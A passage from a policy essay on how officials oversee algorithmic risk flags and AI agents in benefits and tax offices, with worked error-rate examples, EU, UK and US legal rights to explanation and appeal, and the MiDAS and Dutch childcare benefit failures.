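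The arrangement is also odd. Green and Kak (2021) observe in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* that agencies ask people to oversee algorithms that the agencies bought to make up for people's deficiencies. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an official and a model can still correct each other if their errors are unrelated.

Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead.

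*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to studies with real overseers. A checklist is much cheaper, but it can confirm only that an official has an override button. In a study, reviewers would monitor a system for a set time while testers recorded how many wrong outputs the reviewers noticed, whether they stepped in when necessary and whether their overrides were correct.

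*READY or Not* (2026) proposes a way to decide whether an AI agent is fit for use in an organisation. It accepts that mandatory review can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking, so it requires someone to measure the reviewers' success rate or openly assume one, and then judges the human and the machine together. For the invented office, the question before launch would be whether officials uphold more than 6.4% of false flags, which is much more useful than asking whether there is a human in the loop.

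The Joint Research Centre reached a conclusion closer to Green's. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends moving from individual oversight to a system that addresses human and machine bias together. This would include continuous monitoring of results, guidelines on overriding the model, and data for reviewers on their own performance and biases.

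Institutional oversight also misses some problems. People who set objectives and review aggregate results can cover a very large system, but they see harm to individuals late, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Approval before launch is also weak evidence of how the office will perform two years later, when the vendor has updated the model and a quarter of the reviewers have left.

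Green's argument seems right about approval. Having an official review every flag is not a reason to adopt a model unless the office knows how well the official does it. But even officials who catch only one error in ten would spare 3,420 people a wrongful debt in the invented office, and no public hearing could examine those files one at a time.

Most agencies are far from testing their reviewers, because they don't always document tests of the model itself. The inspector general who oversees the IRS examined five of its AI uses and found no testing documentation for four, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Officials said they had checked the data but had not prioritized documenting the checks. The IRS accepted the inspector general's recommendations.

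### Remedies, and the evidence for them

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists what it describes as known remedies for weak review. Officials should judge the case before they see the recommendation, receive a range instead of a single figure, write down their reasons whether they agree or disagree, and have enough time to think. The office should also audit a sample of the cases in which they agreed with the recommendation.

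These remedies are sensible, but they have been tested little, and the case for most of them still rests on reasoning about how they should work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on oversight as mostly conceptual work or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and reports a gap between that research and what overseers actually do.

Judging first means that the official reaches a provisional answer before the software shows the model's. This should work well for recommendations, because an official who then changes her mind has to explain to herself why. It works less well for selection, where an official who receives a file already knows that the model flagged it. DWP addresses this by hiding the flag and mixing in random requests, but its success depends on how many are random. If the invented office replaced 500 of its 5,000 flagged claims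 with random ones, about 22% of the claims in the queue would still be overpaid, compared with 3% of all claims, and officials would soon learn to suspect every claim in it. DWP's published results do not compare employees who see the flag with employees who don't, so they cannot show how much hiding it helps.

Planted test cases measure the error rate directly. The office slips in files that are known to be in order, marks them as flagged, counts how many flags its officials uphold and stops the letters before they go out. If officials uphold the flag on 10 of 100 such files, the true rate probably lies between about 5% and 17%. That range is too wide to show whether officials are above or below the 6.4% at which the model starts to hurt claimants. With 400 files and 40 wrongly upheld, the range narrows to about 7% to 13%, which is above 6.4%, but the test takes 8% of the office's yearly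 reviews. Planted files also test only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. The test would miss a rule that is itself wrong, like Robodebt's averaging, because the people who made up the files would have applied the same rule.

Requiring officials to give a written reason for agreeing with the model, as well as for overriding it, deals with the problem of the hour-long memo. If they can agree with a click but must write a reason to override, disagreeing takes more work. In the calculation above, removing the extra hour raises the *q* below which the official clears a claim from 8% to 17%. This is an improvement, but she would still have to be 83% sure that a claim should be cleared, because most wrongly billed claimants never object and so never cause her any trouble.

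How officials are asked to explain their decisions also matters. If they can write "information consistent with flag", they will. A better form would ask which document shows the undeclared income and what possible explanations for it the official looked for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) offers some support for this. It describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident in their supervision but missed defects that produced no visible sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the specific fault. The study was about software rather than benefits, but officials could make the same mistake.

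Of these options, auditing cases where the reviewer agreed with the model seems to offer the best value. Offices tend to check overrides, because an override departs from the norm and may cost money. In the hypothetical office, this means checking the wrong cases.

| Officials' decision | Number | Wrong | Errors found in 100 rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld the flag | 1,520 | 380 wrongful debts | 25 |
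| Overrode the flag | 3,480 | 60 missed overpayments | about 2 |

Rechecking 100 cases in which the official agreed with the model would reveal within weeks that a quarter of the debts are wrong. The office could also have a second official review every upheld flag before it sends a letter. If the second official also upholds one in ten of the wrong ones, only 38 wrongful debts would remain. This would require 1,520 more reviews, and the second official would clear about 57 real overpayments by mistake. These figures assume that the two officials make unrelated errors. A second official who sees that the model flagged a case and a colleague confirmed it will find it harder to disagree than the first one did, so the office should hide both facts from her.

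A workload limit is the simplest remedy and the one managers like least. It can cap the number of files a day or the time at the screen before a break. The limit is hard to set in advance because an office can't tell from a model's accuracy how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, the first needed human review of 29.6% of its tasks and the second 39.2%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks. The first system was probably better at identifying its doubtful answers. An office that compared the two on accuracy alone could easily buy the one that needs more review than its staff can handle.

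### When an agent prepares the file

All these remedies assume that the official has the evidence and only needs to look at it properly. That assumption fails when software gathers the evidence. An AI agent is a system built around a language model that carries out a series of steps without a person directing each one. It might search several databases, read the letters it finds and write a summary. The official then judges whatever the agent gives her.

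The IRS is piloting an AI agent that would prepare potential fraud cases for employees. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* reports that Jim Clifford, who directs the agency's return integrity and compliance services, described the tool at a conference in November 2026. The IRS already uses machine-learning models to pick out unusual tax returns, which it compares with other data to judge the risk of fraud or identity theft. When a taxpayer replies to the agency's letter, the new agent would "review the response, summarize it, build a case" and pass it to an employee for a decision. Clifford said that employees would still make the judgments. He gave no date for deployment.

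Salesforce, whose agents the IRS began using in 2025, gave a similar assurance. In Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025), a company representative said that the agents may not make final decisions or pay out funds. Both assurances cover only the final decision, but an agent that prepares the case can determine the outcome earlier, while the office is still establishing the facts.

Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, gives a hypothetical example. The IRS holds a woman's tax return for an identity check. She replies that she has moved house and sends her employer's letter, her lease and a utility bill as proof. The AI agent summarizes these as "address documents provided". An employee with a queue to get through reads the summary and keeps the hold in place. Nothing in the summary is false, but the woman cannot tell whether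 anyone read the employer's letter, and it may not occur to her to ask.

An omission is harder to catch than a wrong statement. If a summary gives a claimant's monthly rent as 9,000, an alert official will probably notice. But if it leaves out a key payslip, it looks the same as the summary for a claimant who never sent one, and the official can't detect the omission by reading it more carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the work as it happens.

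Suppose the invented office introduces an agent to summarise claimants' replies, and the agent leaves out the decisive document in 5% of the 3,800 correct claims. Officials have no grounds to clear the flags on those 190 claims, so all 190 people get a debt. Officials still wrongly uphold one in ten of the other 3,610 flags, or 361. Wrongful debts rise from 380 to 551, although officials work as carefully as before. Their override rate would fall a little, and the office might take this as a sign that the flags had improved.

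Michigan's health department uses an AI tool to check food-assistance cases before it issues payments. Its chief operating officer, David Knezek, told a state senate subcommittee that the tool had read 17,500 cases in three months, far more than a team could read in a year. In about 1,500 case reads, it found more than $150,000 of potential errors, or roughly $100 per read, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, has requested records that show how well the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English.

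The $150,000 is a total of *potential* errors. Interpreting it requires knowing how many of these errors caseworkers confirmed and how many were underpayments. It would also help to know about the cases where the tool found nothing, since a clean result gives a caseworker a reason not to look again.

Michigan has a strong incentive to use the tool. A new federal law makes states with error rates above 6% pay up to 15% of the benefits, and Michigan's rate was nearly 10% last year. The ACLU's lawyer worries that this incentive encourages wrongful denials. It could put the whole agency in the same position as the official with the memo, who risks less by wrongly agreeing with the machine than by wrongly disagreeing with it.

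People could feasibly check the tool's work. At ten minutes a case, checking all 17,500 reads would take about 2,900 hours, or roughly six people working full time for the three months. Checking a random sample would take much less time.

### Finding what the agent left out

Reviewers can't find an omission by reading only the summary, so the office has to keep the material that the agent worked from. FedScoop's report does not state whether IRS employees will receive the taxpayer's original documents along with the summary. Thornhill points out that it also does not state whether the agency will keep the summary or tell taxpayers that software wrote it.

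| What the office keeps | What a checker can find with it |
|---|---|
| Every document the claimant sent, with a numbered list | Evidence that the summary leaves out |
| Each search the agent ran, including those that returned nothing | A register it never consulted, or searched under a misspelt name |
| The summary as the official saw it, with a source for each statement | Statements without a source, and documents that no statement draws on |
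| The version of the model, its instructions and the tools it could use | Other files from the same period that may have the same gap |
| Which original documents the official opened | Decisions that rest on the summary alone |

An agency that saves storage by keeping only an agent's inputs may be unable to reproduce a decision when somebody complains, according to *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026). Outside companies supply many of the models behind such agents and update them on their own schedule, so an agency can lose the ability to reproduce an old result even if it changes nothing itself. Fixing the version number doesn't fully solve this, because the rest of the software around the model changes too. In Han's experiment with credit data, a routine update moved a refused applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to carry it across the threshold, so an auditor who had only the updated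 model could not have reproduced the refusal.

Han argues that the more authority an institution gives an agent, the more evidence it must keep. He would require less for an agent that only summarises a file, because a human still makes the decision. This seems too relaxed for public money, since the agent in Thornhill's example only summarises and could still cost a household its refund. How much evidence the office should keep depends on whether the official works from the original documents or only from the summary.

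With the originals on file, someone who has not seen the agent's summaries can read a random sample of complete files, note what matters in each, and compare the notes with what the agent wrote. If the agent leaves out something decisive in 5% of files, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one such case. If the rate is 1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. The office should draw the sample from all the files the agent prepared, including those where the official agreed and the claimant never complained, because a claimant who doesn't know what the official saw has little reason to object.

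## Legal rights to reasons, human review and appeal

Countries differ on whether an office must tell a claimant, if she asks, what its model and its official each contributed to her debt. In Europe, this has depended mainly on how much the official did. The strongest European rights apply to decisions that a machine makes alone, which gives offices a reason to put an official at the end of the process, even one who never changes anything.

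### Article 22 and the decision without a human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers public bodies as well as firms. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. This right applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similar degree. Stopping a benefit easily meets the last condition. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their economic situation or reliability. Calculating a person's risk score therefore counts as automated processing.

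The article allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. Public bodies mostly need the third, because a tax bill is not a contract and someone who needs a benefit cannot freely refuse consent. The German rule that lets tax offices assess returns entirely by machine is one such law.

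This exception is also the least specific about safeguards. For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees at least the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it requires only "suitable measures", which the legislature chooses. Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, lists the same rights and adds a right to an explanation of the decision, but the preamble only guides how courts read the binding articles. The same recital names monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a legitimate purpose for such laws. Article 23 also lets governments restrict most of the regulation's individual rights to protect tax collection or social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

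### When the score is already the decision

In 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled against what companies had generally assumed, that Article 22 did not apply if a human made the final decision. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and had not made a decision, while at the bank an employee had made the final decision. Together, these points would have meant that neither SCHUFA nor the bank had made an automated decision.

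The Court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, the Court relied on the fact that the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was low. It also reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave the most influential part of the process outside the safeguards.

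A benefits agency that buys risk scores from a contractor fits this pattern closely. The ruling does not directly settle whether claimants have the same rights when an agency builds the model itself and its own staff act on the score, though it would be odd if claimants lost rights because the agency did the scoring in-house.

The invented office would probably fall outside the ruling, because its officials uphold 1,520 of 5,000 flags, or about 30%, far from almost all. If they upheld 95%, a claimant would have a good case that the flag had decided the matter. The Court set no percentage, and the agreement rate is an imperfect test because careful officials using a very accurate model could agree with it as often as careless officials using a poor one. Planted test files can show whether officials are checking carefully, but a claimant who sues will rarely have results from such a test.

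A flag can also have an effect before an official sees it. If the software freezes a payment until someone reviews the case, the freeze is itself a decision made without a human. For a household that lives on the payment, the freeze would probably be serious enough for Article 22 to apply. The office would then need a law that authorises the automatic freeze, even if an official reviews the case carefully a week later.

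### What an explanation has to contain

In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court that had to enforce this finding asked the Court what the firm must provide.

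According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on its ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). Handing over the algorithm does not meet the requirement, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

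The invented office could write a short but adequate letter to the claimant with 4 points on its card. The office would tell her that it added 3 points because her employer's record did not match her claim and 1 point because she had sent no update for 24 months, and that without the mismatch she would have had 1 point and no flag. A reason code alone, such as "income does not match records", would probably be inadequate because it does not show how the office used the record.

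The words "actually applied" may be harder to satisfy with opaque models, because an after-the-fact explanation does not always match what the model did. The Court did not ban such explanations, but an office that relies on them should expect questions about how it knows they are true.

Vendors often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a firm cannot decide this for itself and must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the secret. A country also may not have a rule that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at risk. A public office that buys its model should therefore make sure the contract lets it give such information to a judge.

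Both rulings concern decisions that count as automated. If an official has really weighed the evidence, the claimant cannot rely on this right to learn about the model's logic. She must depend on the general duty to give reasons under her country's administrative law. An official can often meet that duty by describing the facts of the case without mentioning that a model selected the case.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

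The EU's AI Act of 2024 is harder to avoid by adding a human to the decision. It places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that qualify. One is AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Another is AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, except AI used to detect financial fraud. That exception applies only to the credit entry, so a benefits agency cannot rely on it for its own fraud model.

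It is less clear whether the entry on benefits covers a model that only picks claims for review. An agency could argue that officials rather than the model evaluate eligibility. A claimant could reply that a score for the chance of an overpayment estimates whether she is entitled to the money, and that the agency uses it to reclaim benefits. The claimant's reading seems better, but the wording leaves room for dispute. The Act also exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, such as those that give individual claimants a risk score.

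Tax administration is not on the list. The preamble states that AI for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. A model that selects tax returns for audit is therefore generally exempt from the high-risk duties, although tax administrations are among the heaviest users of such models. The exemption does not cover criminal tax investigations, which are not administrative proceedings, and a tax office that pays family benefits would probably fall under the entry on benefits for that part of its work.

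The Act also does not cover systems that only apply rules written by people, because its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. It would therefore not cover income averaging like Robodebt's.

For systems that do qualify, Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and disregard its output, and stop the system. The article explicitly mentions automation bias. Under Article 26, the office using the system must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell people that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. An office could formally meet most of these duties without measuring how many wrong flags its officials uphold.

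Article 86 gives the individual a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an office bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so an official who reviewed every document would still have to explain the model's part. This makes it the more useful right in most hybrid decisions. But it entitles the person only to an explanation, and she has to rely on other rights to change the result.

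The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A regulation postponing them took effect on 27 July, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The new date for the uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported from the agreed text. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably be of little use to claimants before then. The Act as first adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make many of their older systems comply.

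### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the article would have set out when automated decisions are allowed and would no longer have been framed as a right. The Commission also wanted to make it easier to call such a decision "necessary" for a contract. A lender could then have automated its refusals even if a clerk could do the job equally well.

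The campaign group Liberties warned that the changes could lead to more automated welfare decisions. The easier test for contracts would have little effect on this, because welfare agencies rely on authorising laws. Dropping the right is a more serious concern for claimants, because courts read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read a list of permissions more broadly.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22 from its first compromise in February 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a later text that restored part of the proposal. This text kept the prohibition and the right but added the easier test for contracts to the preamble. A May draft from the Council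 added that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

Another change in the package would let some organisations skip the usual notice about how they use personal data. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the May text denies this exemption to public authorities, so a benefits office would still have to tell claimants how it uses their data.

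The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* mentions no change to Article 22, which suggests that the spring compromise survived. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position. Parliament had more than 1,000 amendments to deal with and no date for a vote, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) notes that a June draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies, as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

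### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The new rules have been in force since February 2026.

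The wording makes it harder to rely on an official who merely clicks "confirm". But the Act doesn't require the official to have enough time or to see the original documents, so courts and the regulator will have to decide how much these matter. An employee who decides a Universal Credit advance from the claim information, without seeing the risk score, and who has the power to approve it would very likely meet the standard, while an official who upholds an agent's summary in 30 seconds probably should not.

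The Act also lifts the general prohibition on solely automated decisions with significant effects. Organisations may now make these decisions as long as they tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Something close to the old prohibition remains for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so decisions about disability benefits get more protection than those about a housing payment that depends on rent and income.

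These safeguards do not apply when an official is meaningfully involved in the decision, on the assumption that the claimant has already received the human attention they would provide. That is reasonable when the official is good at the job, but a claimant whose official is conscientious but wrong has to use the ordinary appeal process for the benefit, which is separate from data protection law.

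### Hearings in the United States

American constitutional law focuses more on what the government takes away than on how it reached the decision. The Constitution forbids federal and state governments to deprive people of property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare payments as something close to property for people who are legally entitled to them.

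New York City had let recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments, but gave them a full hearing only afterwards. The Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because a family wrongly cut off and without other income could go hungry while it waited for a decision. Recipients must get timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance to speak and to question opposing witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker. They may bring a lawyer, though the state need not pay for one. The decision-maker must state reasons and rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing.

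A letter that states only "our system rated your claim as high risk" would fail this test, because nobody could prepare an answer to it. An unexplained score would also be poor evidence at the hearing, so the office would have to produce the employer's record or the bank statement behind it. *Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit, and the Court has not decided whether first-time applicants have the same protection.

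Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* limited the ruling. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after the agency reviewed his medical reports and a questionnaire he had filled in. The Court decided that he could wait for his hearing until after the payments stopped. It weighed three factors, which courts still use:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure takes it away wrongly, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
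3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Disability benefits don't depend on need, so the Court assumed that many recipients could rely on other income or on welfare. It also thought that deciding on paper worked better for medical reports than for disputes in which an official must judge whether someone is telling the truth.

The factors can be turned into a rough sum for the invented office. A safeguard is worth having when

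*wrongful stoppages avoided* × *harm of each* > *cost of the safeguard*

Suppose the office stops a payment whenever an official upholds a flag, which happens 1,520 times a year and is wrong 380 times. It considers offering each person a telephone hearing first. The hearings would cost 40 each, or 60,800 in all, and would prevent half of the wrongful stoppages, or 190. Until the hearings, the office would also keep paying the 1,140 people whose claims really are overpaid. If each receives another 100 that the office never recovers, that adds 114,000. The total is 174,800, or 920 for each wrongful stoppage prevented.

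If the benefit is a family's only income and a later appeal takes three months, a hearing before the benefit stops is well worth the 920. If the benefit is a supplement of 30 a month, the hearing can probably wait until afterwards, provided the office pays back whatever it wrongly withheld. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction between the two cases, though without doing this calculation.

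The parties may disagree about which error rate to use for the second factor. The office could report that it wrongly stops only 380 of its 100,000 claims, or 0.4%. A claimant's lawyer would answer that a quarter of all stoppages are wrong. The parties in *Mathews* had the same disagreement, with reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which cases they counted. The lawyer's figure is more useful for deciding whether to offer a hearing before payments stop, because it covers only the people who would get one.

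A hearing may not be the best safeguard against a faulty model. If the flags come from an error in one employer's records, correcting those records could spare dozens of people at once. The second factor allows "substitute" safeguards, but a court deciding one person's case is more likely to consider what the office should have offered that person.

### Reasons for credit refusals, and federal rules for AI

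In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the reasons for a credit refusal, whether a human or a model made the decision. The Act and its main regulation generally require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A statement that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets her get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

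The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers government lenders too, so a farmer refused a federal loan is entitled to reasons. Unlike Article 22, the Act applies regardless of how much an official contributed to the decision. However, it gives her no right to have a human reconsider the refusal, and the lender need not tell her what would have led to approval.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued rules on their use of AI in April 2025. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who oversee them, and offer human review and appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer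 grants a waiver.

These rules are instructions to agencies, and claimants cannot sue to enforce them. They also don't bind the states, which run food assistance and much of the rest of American welfare, so they don't cover Michigan's tool for checking food-assistance cases. An agency can also argue that a flag is not the "principal basis" for a decision if an official decides each case afterwards, which is similar to the argument that failed in SCHUFA.

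### Weaker rights for people under investigation

Nearly all the rights to reasons, review and appeal arise only after an adverse decision. Discrimination law still applies to selection, and Europeans can ask what data an office holds about them, subject to exceptions.

| Rule | The office refuses or stops a payment | The model selects a claim for review |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review and challenge, if the decision was in effect automated | Usually nothing, unless the selection itself has a serious effect |
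| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the model's role | Usually nothing until a decision follows |
| UK data law | Information, human intervention and challenge, if no human was meaningfully involved | The same, but only if the selection itself is a significant decision |
| US due process | Notice and a hearing, before or after | Usually nothing, because the office has not yet taken anything |
| US credit law | Specific reasons | No reasons while the lender is still deciding |

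Some laws deliberately widen the gap. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets government departments withhold the risk category they have given a person if disclosure would stop a system for collecting tax or tackling benefit fraud from working effectively. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Hannah v. Larche* (1960) that a body that only investigates need not give people the rights they would have at a trial. French law comes closer to covering hybrid decisions. An authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must tell the person and, on request, explain how much the algorithm contributed and how it weighted the data. But French law also makes an exception where disclosure would harm the detection of offences, which covers much of the work on fraud.

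There are good reasons for some of this. A hearing before every review would mean 5,000 hearings a year in the invented office, most of them for people whose reviews would not have led to a debt. Advance notice would also give people who are cheating time to hide or alter evidence.

A claimant selected for review may have to find months of bank statements and can lose her payment if she misses a deadline. This weakens the usual justification for not giving reasons, that selection changes nothing for the person. In 2020 the district court in The Hague found that a fraud-risk report significantly affects a person's private life, even though the report has no legal effect of its own. Once a review is over, secrecy matters less, and the office could tell the claimant whether a model, a tip or a random draw had selected her and which records had counted against her.

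At present, the people whom officials clear are the least likely to learn any of this. In the invented office, 3,420 people a year go through a review and prove that their claims are in order. They have no adverse decision to appeal, so no tribunal examines why the model selected them, and it may select them again the next year.

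## How a challenge to a decision works, and why it has failed

The 380 people whom the invented office wrongly bills each year receive a decision they can appeal. Whether an appeal helps them depends on practical details, such as whether the letter names the employer whose record led to the debt. Programmes in Michigan, the Netherlands, Britain and Australia all let people object, yet together they wrongly billed or cut off hundreds of thousands of people.

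### A challenge that works

Suppose one of the 380 is a hospital cleaner. The office writes to tell her that her employer reported earnings of 1,800 for March, that she declared 600, and that it therefore overpaid her by 400. It also cites the rule that reduces her benefit as her earnings rise, and gives her a deadline for objecting. She earned 600 in each of January, February and March, so she can guess from the figures that her employer reported all three months' earnings as March's.

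She asks for the evidence and gets a copy of the employer's entry, which records the whole quarter's pay under March. She sends three payslips to an official who did not make the first decision and can cancel the debt. While he reviews the case, the office keeps paying her benefit and does not collect the debt. He cancels the debt. The office then searches for other claimants with the same employer and finds that the payroll clerk made the same mistake for 39 more people, most of whom never objected.

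If the letter had stated only the 400, she would not have known which payslips to send. If the official had seen only the total, he would have had nothing to compare her payslips with. If the office had deducted the 400 from her next payment, she might have had to borrow to pay her rent, or given up and accepted the debt. And if the office had stopped after closing her case, the other 39 would still owe money.

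Some people who do owe money will object just to gain time, but freezing their debts costs the office little. If each of the 1,140 people with real overpayments delayed repaying 400 for three months, the delayed repayments would total 456,000. At an interest rate of 4% a year, the delay would cost the office about 4,600, or 4 per person, plus any debts that became uncollectable in the meantime.

### Facts, inferences and rules

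The cleaner disputed a fact, but another claimant might accept every fact in the file and dispute what the office inferred from them. For example, her bank statement might correctly show a transfer of 300 from her sister, which the office treats as undeclared income although it was a loan. The statement has no error to correct, so an official has to decide that the transfer doesn't prove she had undeclared income.

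A third kind of complaint challenges the rule the office used, as in the case of the fruit picker whose yearly income it spread over 26 fortnights. The income figure and the division are correct, but the law bases her benefit on what she earned in each fortnight.

| What the claimant disputes | Example | What can settle it | Who else may be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The employer reported a quarter's pay as one month's | Payslips | Other people with the same employer |
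| An inference | The office treats a loan as earnings | The sister's account, and an official's judgment | Anyone with similar transfers |
| A rule | The office averages yearly income | The statute | Everyone with uneven earnings |

Many offices have a procedure only for the first kind. The fruit picker then has to present her complaint as a correction to her figures. She sends her payslips, the office recalculates her benefit, and the averaging continues for everyone else.

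A risk score is harder to dispute than any of these, because a person can't prove that she doesn't resemble people who were overpaid. A debt should therefore never be based on a score alone.

### Michigan and the notices nobody read

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported and could find a claimant guilty of fraud without human involvement. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, plus interest.

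When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which included a question about whether she had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire did not explain what had made the agency suspicious. She had ten days to answer, and the software treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The agency put many of these questionnaires in online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Some people first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund, after the 30 days for an appeal had passed.

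The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. Of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of the other 22,589, in which an employee had played some part, 44% were wrong, which is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much the employees helped.

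The state refunded about $21 million. In 2019 a federal appeals court let claimants sue officials for denying them due process. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate case in state court.

A better letter would have helped only the people who opened it. For the others, the agency needed a different rule for handling missing replies. It could have tried a second address or a phone call, and it could have required other evidence of intent before recording a fraud, because a missing reply is weak evidence of intent.

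### The Netherlands and the officials who could not help

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority settles the final amount after the year ends. From the mid-2000s until 2019, it wrongly told parents to pay money back, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. Officials first estimated that 26,000 parents were affected.

The sums were so large because the authority read the law as all or nothing. Suppose a parent's childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000 of it, and she could prove she had paid the provider €11,500. The authority would have made her repay the whole €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have required about €420.

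From 2013 the authority also used a machine-learning model to score applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the system didn't show these officials why an application had scored highly. An official who doesn't know whether a high score came from a missing contract or an odd income figure can't test the suspicion. He can only ask for more documents, and he can't tell the parent which one would settle the matter. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official who saw the reasons for a score might have questioned that.

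Parents had no better access to the evidence. Some finally received their files in late 2019, but officials had blacked out page after page.

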